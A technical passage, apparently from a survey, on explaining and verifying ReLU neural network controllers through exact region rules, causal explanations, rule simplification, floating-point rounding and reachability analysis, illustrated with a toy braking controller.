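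Suppose that the gap shrinks by half the closing speed in each time step, and that the speed stays constant while the car cruises. A car that starts with a gap of 10 and a speed of 2 has a gap of 9 one step later, and still cruises. We can calculate in two ways how fast it would have had to approach for the controller to brake at that moment. If we change only the speed input and leave the gap at 9, the speed has to exceed 9. If we change the speed from the start to v, the gap becomes 10 − v/2, and braking begins at a speed of 7.25. Both figures are right, but an accident investigator probably wants the second.

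Computing a causal explanation requires a causal model of the road in addition to the network. Halpern's models exclude feedback, but a controller's action changes the gap it measures next. The model therefore needs new gap and speed variables for each time step.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, measured how much dependencies between inputs can matter. They join a structural causal model of the inputs to a ReLU network and find every minimal actual cause of the network's output under Halpern's 2015 definition. In their example, a bank's network gives a high-risk rating to a loan applicant with high income, high expenses and negative cashflow. Removing the high expenses lowers the rating, so they are a cause. The rating stays high if only the negative cashflow is removed, because the model's equations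 then give this applicant unsecured exposure, another risk factor. But the rating does fall if unsecured exposure is also held at its actual value, so negative cashflow is a cause too.

On artificial test problems, treating the inputs as independent gave 59% more causes and recovered only a third of the true minimal ones. Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that flags American households on food assistance for checks on benefit errors. Ignoring dependencies between the inputs raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of those found were spurious. The case study apparently covered only 11 households. They judged which causes were spurious using a causal model they built from the programme's regulations, so a mistake in that model would carry over to the causes.

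The running time of their algorithm depends mainly on the number of variables in the causal model, and varying the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden neurons made little difference. The algorithm finished every test with up to 28 variables within the three-minute limit. However, all the inputs must be yes-or-no variables. With continuous inputs such as a gap and a speed, finding all the causes is no longer a finite search, and they leave that case open.

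### A crash on an obstructed track

Work on actual causation in running neural controllers has only just begun. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) study a simulated car whose neural network steers around circular obstacles using laser scans. They explain a crash by finding a smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same crash when all the others are removed.

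They argue that methods developed for image classifiers give wrong answers here unless a developer adapts them:

- A classifier receives its whole input at once, but a car may crash before it has observed some of the obstacles. Those cannot be part of the explanation.
- Removing an obstacle may make the car hit a different one. It still crashes, but this is another failure, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original one. In the experiments, two crashes count as the same if the car hits the same obstacle.
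- An obstacle can be absent, but a track must have some shape. The shape therefore stays fixed, and every explanation implicitly includes it.

In 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, the median explanation contained two or three obstacles. Trying every combination took a median of 64 simulation runs with 6 obstacles and 1,152 with 15. A search that first estimated each obstacle's responsibility from 200 random runs needed 399 runs in total with 15 obstacles and still found explanations of the smallest possible size. With 6 or 9 obstacles, this search took more runs than trying every combination.

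These explanations refer to things on the track. A region rule for the same controller could not, because its conditions would compare weighted sums of pixels in the laser image. Like region rules, though, these explanations are sufficient conditions. Elimelech and colleagues do not look for the smallest sets of obstacles whose removal would have prevented the crash. They leave that to future work and concede that such sets may be better for explaining failures.

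### Explaining an action by its effects

Woods and colleagues use region rules to answer "why" and "why not" questions that come from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, by Prashan Madumal, Tim Miller and two colleagues. That paper also uses the term "minimally complete explanation", but for a different kind of explanation, one that traces an action forward to its effects and to the reward the agent was trained to collect.

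The method relies on an *action influence model*, a structural causal model of the environment in which every arrow belongs to an action. Its main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with nine state variables and four actions. For example, the number of the agent's units depends on its supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains units. Each variable has one equation for every action that affects it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) points out that we can also read the model as a separate structural causal model for each action.

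A developer builds and uses the model in three stages:

1. The developer draws the arrows by hand, and so decides which variables can affect which.
2. While the agent trains, a regression algorithm learns the equations from recorded steps. Each step updates only the equations for the action taken.
3. To explain an action, a program follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the variables that earn reward.

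The whole chain is a complete explanation. The minimally complete explanation keeps the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the reward, and the reward variables. For building a supply depot, the chain runs from supply depots to the agent's units and then to destroyed enemy units and buildings.

To answer a "why not" question, the program also computes the chain for the action not taken, using the equations to simulate the values under which that action would have been the better choice. It then reports only the variables that differ, following Miller's account of contrast. When asked why the agent did not build barracks, it answers that building a supply depot was more desirable in order to have more supply depots, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings. This answer is based on the number of depots, which was one in the actual case and three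 in the simulated alternative.

This procedure does not examine the agent's network. To check that the model still fits the agent, Madumal and colleagues used it to predict the agent's next action in six tasks. With the best of three regression methods, accuracy was 95% in StarCraft II, 86% in cart-pole and between 70% and 74% in three other tasks. It was only 57% for a walking robot, whose continuous actions the model cannot handle properly. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) criticises both this accuracy and the need to supply the causal graph in advance. Madumal and colleagues also acknowledge the second weakness. The same group's follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds explanations of actions that the agent takes because they make a later action possible.

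### The StarCraft study

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people recruited online, with 30 in each of four groups. One group saw only video of the game. Another saw explanations that named a relevant variable, such as "this action is likely to increase P". The other two saw causal explanations, one in the standard form and the other in a more detailed form that included smaller component actions.

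Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why" and "why not" questions about each. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none, for a maximum of 16.

| Explanations shown | Mean score | p-value against no explanation | p-value against relevant variables |
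|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, standard | 10.90 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 0.097 | 0.316 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.930 | – |
| None | 8.53 | – | 0.930 |

The standard causal explanations improved predictions significantly over both baselines, but the detailed version did not. For comparison, someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8. Participants also rated the standard explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones. They did not report understanding the agent significantly better, and none of the four measures of trust differed significantly.

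The study is good evidence that explaining effects and goals can help people predict an agent. It does not support region rules, because their content is different and no participant saw them. The study also used the task where the causal model predicted the agent best, and Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that the model's equations relied on a strong assumption of linearity.

### What made the network choose, and what the action was for

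Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reports a distinction from earlier work between methods that explain how an agent's perception affects its actions and methods that explain how its choice of action affects the outcome. Region rules are the first kind, and action influence models are the second.

Suppose the example car brakes at a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 7. The region rule, without its irrelevant conditions, gives the explanation "because 3v > 2g + 9". An action influence model might give "to lower the closing speed, because the goal is to avoid a collision". Both explain why the car braked, but neither can replace the other.

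If a wrong weight made the car brake on an empty road, the explanation from the influence model would still be that the car braked to lower the closing speed, because braking does lower it. This would sound reasonable but hide the fault, whereas the region rule would show the condition that triggered the braking. On ice, the region rule would stay the same even though braking would hardly slow the car. Only a model of the car and the road could show that braking no longer served its purpose.

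The weights do not contain the network's purpose. Two developers could produce the same network, one by rewarding it for avoiding collisions and the other by training it to imitate a cautious driver. The region rules would be identical in both cases, so a reader could not tell from them whether the network had been rewarded for avoiding collisions.

Controllers trained by Q-learning come closest to an exception, because each of their action scores estimates the total reward that will follow from the action. A region rule for such a controller can therefore show that braking had the highest estimated reward, and its score formulas show how the estimates depend on the gap and the speed. The formulas do not show which outcomes the reward would come from, such as a shorter journey or an avoided crash, or whether the estimates were right.

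## Shortening exact rules and making them readable

Before simplification, a region rule has one condition per hidden neuron and one per rival action, and each condition can involve every input. For the eight-input controller from an earlier section, the rule had 131 conditions. Removing redundant conditions shortens the rule, but with eight inputs, a region that doesn't touch the limits of the state space has at least nine faces, so its rule keeps at least nine conditions. Woods and colleagues concede that their explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" because of the number and complexity of the constraints.

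Some methods keep the rules exact for the original network. Others replace the network with one that has shorter rules, or give up part of the exactness guarantee.

### Merging rules with the same action

In the example controller's list of 11 rules, a new rule begins wherever a neuron switches, even if the car keeps braking. A user who only wants to know when the car brakes doesn't need those borders. Removing the irrelevant conditions, as in the section on "why" questions, turns the five braking rules into these:

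- g ≤ 4 and v > g + 1
- g ≤ 4 and v ≥ 6
- g ≥ 4 and v > 2g − 3
- 3v > 2g + 9
- 2v > g + 9

Any state with g ≤ 4 and v ≥ 6 also satisfies v > g + 1, so that rule is unnecessary. The rules ending in v > g + 1 and v > 2g − 3 meet at g = 4 and together cover exactly the states where the speed exceeds both g + 1 and 2g − 3, so one rule can replace them. This leaves three braking rules. Apart from ties, the car cruises wherever none of the three applies, so its speed must be below g + 1 or below 2g − 3, and also below the other two lines. This gives two cruising rules.

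| Action | Conditions | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| brake | v > g + 1, v > 2g − 3 | 34.25% |
| brake | 3v > 2g + 9 | 36.7% |
| brake | 2v > g + 9 | 30% |
| cruise | v < g + 1, 3v < 2g + 9, 2v < g + 9 | 57.25% |
| cruise | v < 2g − 3, 3v < 2g + 9, 2v < g + 9 | 52% |

These five rules have ten conditions instead of 32, and they are still exact. No exact list of convex rules for this controller can have fewer than five rules. The decision boundary has one corner that juts into the cruising states, at (4, 5), and two that jut into the braking states, at (4.5, 6) and (9, 9). A single convex rule cannot cover all the states around such a corner, so cruising needs at least two rules and braking at least three. The developer could also list only the braking rules and end with "otherwise cruise". That leaves four conditions, but a user who asks why the car cruised would have to check that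 all three braking rules fail.

The shares add up to more than 100% because the rules overlap. At a gap of 1 and a closing speed of 10, all three braking rules apply, and each is a true explanation. But a user who sees only 3v > 2g + 9 could wrongly conclude that, at that gap, the car stops braking once its speed falls to 3⅔. Under another rule, it keeps braking down to 2. The full list gives the right threshold. At a gap of 5, the three rules require speeds above 7, 6⅓ and 7, so braking starts at 6⅓. The "why not" algorithm, which used only one region, put this threshold at 7.

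Merged rules no longer show which neurons were on or how large the scores were, so an engineer looking for a faulty weight would still need the original regions. Deriving the cruising rules from the braking rules can also produce a long list. If a controller had ten braking rules with three conditions each, a cruising state would have to violate at least one condition of every rule, and there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to choose one condition from each. Many of those combinations would be impossible or redundant, but an algorithm has to identify them.

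### What explicit model predictive control offers

Control engineers faced a similar problem before it came up for neural networks. In explicit model predictive control, a computer solves the controller's optimisation problem in advance for all states. The result is a set of convex regions with one linear control law each, the same form as a ReLU controller with a continuous command. The regions can take up too much memory, so engineers merge some of them. *Accelerating MPC by online detection of state space sets* (2020) notes that neighbouring regions often have the same law. The MATLAB function *simplify* merges regions if their laws are identical and their union is convex. The reduced controller returns the exact command for any state inside its regions.

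ReLU networks offer fewer such opportunities. In a network with one hidden layer, the law changes whenever a neuron switches, unless that neuron has no influence on the output, and in the example controller all seven regions have different laws. In deeper networks, a neuron can switch without changing the law if the later neurons it feeds into are off. *SkelEx and BoundEx* (2023) uses this by merging neighbouring regions that have the same gradient, and it does so after each ReLU. This keeps the function exact and avoids handling every activation region separately.

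Limits on the command can shorten the rules further. Suppose the example controller outputs its brake score minus its cruise score, limited to between −1 and 1. The command is then at one of its limits on 87% of the square, where a constant can replace the formulas. *Accelerating MPC* describes earlier methods that treat saturated regions this way.

The order of merging affects how many rules remain. Suppose a developer wants cruising rules that don't overlap. Merging the rules for patterns 000, 010 and 011 first leaves three cruising rules that cannot be merged further, while starting with 000 and 100 can leave two.

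Geyer, Torrisi and Morari, in *Optimal Complexity Reduction of Piecewise Affine Models based on Hyperplane Arrangements*, find an equivalent model with the fewest possible regions. Their algorithm works on the cells formed by extending every border across the whole space. A marking records which side of each border a cell lies on, much as an activation pattern does for neurons. Cells can merge if every cell that matches their shared markings has the same law. The search uses branch and bound, which abandons a partial solution once it cannot beat the best one found, and it solves no further linear programs. To merge rules for a controller like the example, a developer would compare actions instead of laws.

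The journal version, *Optimal complexity reduction of polyhedral piecewise affine systems* (Torrisi, Morari and Geyer, 2008), has Boolean minimisation among its keywords. This technique finds a short logical formula equivalent to a long one, and chip designers use it to simplify circuits. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use a method of this kind in ORCAID to simplify the conditions of merged regions, but those regions belong to a surrogate.

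Merging can take a lot of computation because most methods need the complete set of regions first. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, consider extracting every linear piece impractical for all but very small networks. Extending the borders adds cells. In the example, the three neuron lines and the four lines along the decision boundary cut the square into 25 cells, although the rule list has only 11 pieces. In a deeper network, each flat part of a bent surface needs its own line. Finding the smallest formula is NP-hard in general, so the search can take exponentially long. According to *Accelerating MPC*, constructing all the regions that share the current law takes too long to do while the controller is running.

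Developers can save time by accepting an approximation:

- *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) groups nearby regions with similar coefficients and fits a new formula to each group. On one dataset, the merged model showed that a single logistic regression would have been enough.
- *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) changes the network itself. It shifts the biases of neurons that hardly ever switch so that they stop switching, and merges neurons that switch almost together. In a demonstration on a random network with two hidden layers, the new outputs matched the old ones with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement.
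- *Controller complexity reduction for piecewise affine systems through safe region elimination* removes regions from a predictive controller. The new controller can give different commands, but the method guarantees that the system stays stable and limits the loss in performance.

A high R², like high fidelity, doesn't show whether the two networks agree in a particular state. The stability guarantee would matter to an engineer who plans to install the simplified controller, but it doesn't ensure that the simplified controller's rules accurately describe the original.

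### Training a network to have short rules

A developer who can train a new controller can design it to have short rules. Woods and colleagues propose setting many weights to zero (sparsity) so that each condition involves fewer inputs. They did not test this, but the example controller shows the effect. Two of its six first-layer weights are zero, so two of its neurons give the simple conditions g > 4 and v > 6.

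Sparsity helps less in deeper layers. If every neuron keeps three incoming weights, a condition in the second layer can still involve nine inputs, and the comparison between action scores can involve even more. Woods and colleagues also mention dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training but doesn't by itself set any weights to zero. The principal component analysis they suggest would give the network fewer inputs, but each would be a weighted sum of the original measurements, so the conditions would be shorter without necessarily being clearer.

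Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *MAGNets*, pruned the smallest weights of trained controllers for 16 simulated tasks, removing between 5% and 65% of the weights. In continuous Mountain Car, a controller that kept 35% of its weights earned as much reward as the original. In Lunar Lander, keeping 55% lowered the reward from 280 to 246. The pruned networks had as many neurons as before, so pruning would shorten the conditions in a region rule but might not reduce the number of conditions.

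Their own method does reduce the number of neurons. It first trains a large controller with an extra, narrow layer before the output. It then trains a separate small ReLU network, called a MAGNet, to imitate each neuron in that layer, and keeps the original output weights. This distilled copy replaces the original controller, so its region rules are exact for the system in use, though not for the network it imitates. The table shows some results, with the neurons of all the small networks added together.

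| Task | Hidden neurons, before | Hidden neurons, after | Reward, before | Reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 64 | 8 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 128 | 16 | −61.6 | −76.8 |
| Lunar Lander | 128 | 32 | 280 | 260 |
| Mountain Car | 128 | 64 | −100 | −99 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 64 | 2,091 | 1,898 |
| Humanoid | 128 | 64 | 803 | 862 |

Most of the 16 controllers stayed within about 5% of the original reward, and the worst loss was 25%, in Acrobot. Performance fell further as the rules got shorter. In Lunar Lander, the reward fell to 181 with 24 neurons and 171 with 16.

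Dey and colleagues call the resulting formulas a rule list and describe them as interpretable. For Mountain Car, the list has one formula for each of the three actions, and each formula is a weighted sum of four terms. But each term is the output of a network with 16 neurons, so the formulas don't directly relate the action to the car's position and speed. An if-then rule written in terms of position and speed would start with at least 64 neuron conditions.

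In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues build a network whose rules use boxes of states instead of neuron conditions. An extra layer divides the state space into a grid of boxes and passes on only the limits of the box that contains the current state. The rest of the network turns these limits into the coefficients of a linear law, which the controller applies to the exact state. In one of their rules, if x₁ and x₂ are both between −2 and 0, the command is −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂. A developer can extract this rule by running the network on just one state from the box. The rule's length doesn't depend on the number of neurons, and each of its conditions involves only one input.

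The grid can be very coarse. To reach a preset reward on cart-pole, the controller needed 16 boxes, compared with 254 for a controller with one constant command per box. The controller for a simulated quadrotor with 12 inputs needed only one box, so it is linear. These networks earned rewards comparable to those of standard networks, and training took 6% to 30% longer in the four tasks for which Tian and colleagues give times in the main text. A task that required a finer grid could need many more rules, since splitting each of 12 inputs in two gives 4,096.

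Unlike the output of a ReLU network, the output of this kind of controller can jump at the edge of a box. For example, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0, the laws on the two sides of one edge give 1.578 and 1.597. Tian and colleagues tested whether such jumps matter by adding noise to the measured states, and rewards declined about as much as with standard networks. Their controllers output continuous commands. A controller that instead chose from a list of actions by comparing one linear score per action would again have conditions that mix inputs.

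### Boxes inside a region

Developers who want to keep the original network can describe parts of it with simple ranges. As an earlier section noted, ranges taken from the smallest box around a region can be wrong, while those from a box inside it are exact. Logemann and Veith, in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, compute the largest inner box. For a region with inequalities Ax ≤ b, they solve:

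maximise ln y₁ + … + ln y_d, subject to Ax + A⁺y ≤ b

Here d is the number of inputs, x is the corner of the box with the lowest value of every input, y holds the lengths of the box's sides, and A⁺ is A with its negative entries set to zero. For each inequality, the constraint requires the box's worst corner to satisfy it. For v ≤ g, that corner has the highest speed and the lowest gap. The logarithms make the problem convex but not linear, although Logemann and Veith call it a linear program. Computers can still solve it efficiently.

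For the example region with g ≥ 4, v ≤ 6 and v ≤ g, the largest inner box covers 74% of the region and gives the rule "if the gap is at least 5 and the closing speed is at most 5, then cruise". In Logemann and Veith's own two-dimensional example, the box covers 59.4%. The share can be tiny with more inputs. For the eight-input region from an earlier section, a corner of a box cut off by a hyperplane, it is only 0.24%. Logemann and Veith suggest adding more boxes in the leftover space, but acknowledge that this would make the overview more complex.

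They also simplified the rules by restricting the range of inputs. They analysed a controller that sets one solar inverter to keep the voltages in a simulated power grid near their nominal value. Within the range of voltages that occurred in the simulation, the network had only two regions, and nearly all the data fell in one of them. Two linear formulas with ten voltages each therefore described almost everything the controller did. The formulas are exact within that region but don't apply to a voltage disturbance outside it.

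Short formulas can still be easy to overinterpret. Logemann and Veith conclude that the controller had learned to identify the inverter's own connection point, because its voltage had the largest weight in one formula. But that weight was 0.019, and two other voltages had weights of 0.018. They also report that the voltages rose and fell almost together. If so, shifting weight from one voltage to another would have little effect on the network's output.

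Barua and colleagues present the formula instead of the conditions, and show how much each input contributes to the score. They write that a developer can change any input in the formula and calculate the exact change in the output, but this is true only until a neuron switches. In the example controller, the formula for a gap of 5 and a speed of 5.5 fails once the speed passes 6, like the "why not" answer for that state.

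### Asking for more or less detail

*Fanoos* (Bayani and Mitsch, 2020) answers questions about a learned controller, such as "when do you move at low speed?", and lets the user choose the level of detail. Its answers use a vocabulary that the developer supplies, in which each term has a precise definition. For example, "high" could mean the top 10% of recorded values.

To answer a question, the program divides the input space into boxes and calculates bounds on the controller's output for each box. It discards the boxes where the behaviour asked about cannot occur and splits others to get tighter bounds. It then looks for a small set of terms that together describe the remaining boxes, and gives numerical ranges for any box that no term fits. If the user asks for a more abstract answer, the program can use larger boxes or merge existing ones. Finding the best way to merge boxes is NP-hard,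 so the program uses a faster method that may not find it.

The formal answers include every state where the behaviour occurs, but they may include others. For the example controller, an abstract answer to "when do you brake?" could be "when the closing speed is above 1". This covers 90% of the square, although the car brakes on only 42.25%. A more detailed answer could be "when the gap is at most 5 and the speed is above 1, or when the speed is above 6", which covers 65%. Either answer guarantees that the car never brakes at a speed of 0.5, but not that it brakes at a speed of 7. Region rules instead guarantee that the behaviour occurs in every state they cover. If users ask what the controller "usually" does, the program relies on random samples.

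| Description of when the car brakes | Car always brakes where it applies | Includes every braking state |
|---|---|---|
| One region rule, or a box inside its region | yes | no |
| Complete merged rule list | yes | yes |
| Fanoos, formal answer | no | yes |
| Fanoos, "usually" answer | no | no |

A safety assessor could use the formal answer from Fanoos to rule out braking at low speeds, but a passenger who asks why the car braked needs a condition that guarantees braking.

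### Evidence from readers

Research on exact rules provides little evidence from readers that shorter rules help, although the case for them is plausible. Woods and colleagues discuss readability only in theory, and Logemann and Veith write that the usefulness of their boxes still needs to be evaluated in practice. Dey and colleagues measured reward, size and running time. Bayani and Mitsch tested Fanoos with more than 130 computer-generated dialogues about a pendulum controller and a model of processor use. Requests for more abstraction typically made the answers shorter, and requests for less made them longer. This shows that the controls work, but because the dialogues were computer-generated, it doesn't show whether people understand the answers.

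The StarCraft II study from the previous section comes closest to testing whether an explanation's length matters. Only the less detailed of its two causal explanations helped people significantly, but the two also differed in content, so length may not have been the reason.

Conditions that combine inputs are also harder to check. A reader can check v > 6 at a glance, but 3v > 2g + 9 takes some arithmetic. Avoiding such conditions can make the list longer, as it did for the sheepdog controllers in an earlier section. Experiments are needed to find out whether people prefer a few difficult conditions or many easy ones.

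Some mixed conditions are easier to read because they have a physical meaning. For instance, v > g means that the car would reach the obstacle in less than one unit of time at its current closing speed. For the others, a program can insert the current value of every input but one. At a gap of 5, the merged braking rules then become "the car brakes when the closing speed is above 6⅓", which is exact as long as the gap stays at 5. Researchers could compare these formats by asking people to predict the controller's next action, as in the StarCraft study.

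## What an exact rule guarantees about the running controller

An exact rule of any length guarantees that the network's mathematical function returns the stated action for every real-valued state that satisfies the rule's conditions.

An exact rule's guarantee applies to a function evaluated with unlimited precision, but the controller runs on a processor with limited precision. Other code usually prepares the network's inputs and may change its output, and each action affects later states.

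### Rounding

Processors normally run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. The 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits and the 64-bit format about sixteen.

Rounding can change the action close to the decision boundary. Suppose the example controller receives a gap g of 0.1 and a closing speed v of 1.1. Neither number has an exact binary form, and the 64-bit numbers nearest to them differ from each other by slightly more than 1. Since v > g + 1 for these stored values, the exact rule gives *brake*. But the processor rounds the difference to exactly 1, so the brake score ties with the cruise score. A program that checks the rule in the same arithmetic also finds v > g + 1 to be false, because it rounds g + 1 to the stored value of v.

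Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, changed one pixel of an image by up to a millionth and found that the network's outputs fluctuated irregularly, although no ReLU switched. The computed function is therefore only approximately linear, even inside a single linear region. Jia and Rinard used these floating-point errors to find images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had ruled this out.

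Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how close to the boundary an input has to be for this to happen. The study tested robustness certificates, which guarantee that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a given one. Such a certificate resembles a region rule whose only condition is "within ε of this input". The certifier used exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. Murray searched right beside the decision boundaries of three image classifiers and found false certificates at these distances:

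| Number format | Distances ε with false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A search around ordinary test images found no false certificates in the 32-bit format at the standard distances for these classifiers, which are between 0.141 and 0.3. Rounding is therefore unlikely to matter for most states of a normally trained controller, although the search could have missed some cases. Using a 16-bit format to save memory is likely to produce larger errors.

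The weights can also make rounding errors much larger. Suppose a program computes the example's cruise score as h2 + 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000, which equals h2 + 1 in exact arithmetic. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so at a gap of 6 and a closing speed of 6.5, where h2 + 1 = 3, adding 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. The cruise score comes out as 0, below the brake score of 1.5, so the car brakes even though the exact rule for this state gives *cruise*.

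Murray applied this trick to the three classifiers by adding a constant between one and four million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Each classifier lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search now found false certificates for 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified test images at the standard distances. A company that buys a controller from someone it doesn't trust should therefore check how large the intermediate values become.

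The order of operations matters too. In the example, a program that first subtracts one large constant from the other gets the correct cruise score of 3. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that this order depends on where the network runs and can vary between runs. Verifying the mathematical function with more digits doesn't solve the problem if the deployed program adds its numbers in a different order.

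A developer can protect a rule from rounding by requiring a larger lead. Let δ be an upper limit on the combined rounding error of the two scores anywhere in the region. The condition for each rival action then becomes:

(ŵ_c − ŵ_r)·x + (b̂_c − b̂_r) > δ

The neuron conditions need no extra margin, because δ already includes the effect of any neuron that rounding switches the wrong way. Murray's certifier also adds a proven limit on the rounding error to the lead it requires. Some rules already have enough margin. For "if g ≥ 4, v ≤ 6 and v ≤ g, then cruise", the smallest lead is 1, at a gap of 4, so the rule holds on any processor whose total error stays below 1.

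### Ties and solver tolerances

The rule list for the example controller leaves out states where the two scores are equal. These ties have no area in the square, but they can be common if the sensors report whole numbers. Of the 121 states with whole-number gaps and speeds from 0 to 10, seven are ties. Chang and colleagues assume that the network and their equivalent tree break ties in the same fixed way. A developer who writes out rules should check how the program breaks ties and include that in the rules.

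Rounding can also create ties. An earlier section dropped output functions such as the sigmoid because they preserve the order of the scores, but this is guaranteed only in exact arithmetic. In the 32-bit format, the sigmoids of 20 and 30 both round to 1, so a controller that compares them may take the wrong action. Rounding can even reverse the order. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Comparing the raw scores avoids both problems.

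The solvers that derive explanations usually also work in floating point and allow small violations of their constraints. When the redundancy test gives a result within the solver's tolerance of the limit, the developer should keep the condition, because deleting it could make the rule false, and keeping it will at worst make the rule longer than necessary.

Searches for counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to these errors because they often end near the decision boundary. In their 2026 experiments on ReLU networks, Ignatiev and colleagues counted a change of class only if the new class led by at least 0.0001. In 35.1% of the original witnesses, the lead was about 0.0001, barely enough to meet this requirement. The solver's tolerance was much smaller, at 10⁻⁸, and they ran the trained network on every witness to check its class. These were small classifiers for tabular data, so the share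 could differ for controllers.

The same threshold slightly weakens the guarantees for whole sets of states. If another class wins by less than 0.0001 at some state in the set, the solver doesn't report that state. A developer who wants a strict guarantee could make the solver also report states where the expected class leads by less than a small margin, but some explanations would then become longer.

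### The rest of the policy

A policy often contains more than linear layers and ReLUs. The table shows which common additions keep it piecewise linear.

| Part of the policy | Piecewise linear? | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scaling of inputs | yes | different coefficients |
| Clipping of inputs or commands | yes | more regions |
| Leaky ReLU or hard tanh in hidden layers | yes | same method, with different slopes |
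| Tanh on a continuous command | no | the regions stay exact, but the command follows a curve |
| Tanh or sigmoid in hidden layers | no | the method fails |
| Random choice from the softmax probabilities | scores only | rules for probabilities instead of actions |
| Past measurements as extra inputs | yes | longer conditions |
| Memory that uses only linear layers and ReLUs | yes, at each step | conditions on stored values |
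| Memory with gates, as in an LSTM | no | the method fails |
| Image network with convolutions and ReLUs | yes | conditions on pixels |

Scaled inputs only require a substitution. If the example controller received the gap and speed divided by 10, its condition v > 6 would become v′ > 0.6 for the scaled speed v′, and the developer could convert it back for the user. But the scaling has to stay fixed. Some training programs keep updating the average they subtract from each input, and if the updates continue during operation, the rules change too.

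Clipping replaces values outside a range with the nearest limit. Two ReLUs can reproduce it exactly:

clip(g) = ReLU(g) − ReLU(g − 10)

This gives 0 for negative gaps, g for gaps between 0 and 10, and 10 for larger gaps. Rules that leave out clipping can give the wrong action. Suppose the sensor measures a gap of 14 and a closing speed of 10. Without clipping, the brake score is 8 and the cruise score is 11, so a rule applied to the raw measurements would give *cruise*. With clipping, the network receives a gap of 10, the cruise score falls to 7, and the car brakes.

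If the controller samples its action at random, a linear condition can still guarantee a minimum probability. With two actions and a softmax, an action whose score leads by m has this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 7, braking leads by 2, so the car brakes with 88% probability and otherwise cruises. For a 99% chance of braking, the lead must be at least 4.6, so in that region the condition 3v > 2g + 9 becomes 3v ≥ 2g + 13.6.

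Memory makes rules harder to interpret. If the network receives the last four measurements, the rule's conditions can compare past and present speeds, which a person can still understand. A recurrent network instead passes numbers with no fixed meaning from one step to the next. A condition such as "stored value 3 is above 0.2" may be exact, but the user learns nothing about the road from it. An LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, also multiplies signals together and passes them through sigmoids, so it has no linear regions.

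Image networks built from convolutions and ReLUs are piecewise linear, because a convolution is a weighted sum of pixels, but a rule for such a network could compare thousands of pixels. In many vehicles, a separate program estimates the gap from the image and passes it to the controller. The controller's rules are then exact for the estimated gap. If the true gap is 3 and the program estimates 8, the rule correctly describes how the controller responds to a gap of 8.

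Other software may also override the network, for example to brake in an emergency. A rule for the network alone then gives the network's output, which may not be the action the car took.

### What happens after the decision

A region rule describes one decision, but a safe outcome can depend on many decisions. Suppose, as in the section on causation, that the gap shrinks by half the closing speed in each time step and the closing speed stays constant while the car cruises. Suppose also that braking in one step lowers the closing speed by 2 in the next, to a minimum of zero. The table shows the example controller starting from a gap of 8 and a closing speed of 4.

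| Step | Gap | Closing speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | cruise |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | cruise |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | cruise |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | brake |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | collision |

An exact rule correctly gives each of these four actions, but the car still crashes. If it had braked at step 2 and kept braking, it would have stopped with a gap of 1. The multi-step explanations from an earlier section could show which inputs guaranteed this sequence of actions, but not whether the sequence was safe.

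Reachability analysis combines the controller with a model of how the system moves to determine which states can follow from which others. A forward analysis computes every state that can follow from a given set, and a backward analysis computes every state that leads into a given set. In the example, a backward analysis starts from the collision. If v ≥ 2g, the car collides in the next step whatever it does. The states one step further back are those where the car cruises although v ≥ g, including the state at step 2. These states cover 8% of the square. Continuing the analysis shows that every state with a positive closing speed eventually leads to a collision. This is unsurprising because the controller's weights were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, but nobody could infer it from the eleven exact rules without a model of the brakes.

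Vincent and Schwager use two more ideas to make claims about all future steps. An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. In the example, the states with a closing speed of zero form an invariant set, because the car stays at a constant gap. A *region of attraction* is a set of states from which the system settles at a particular stable point.

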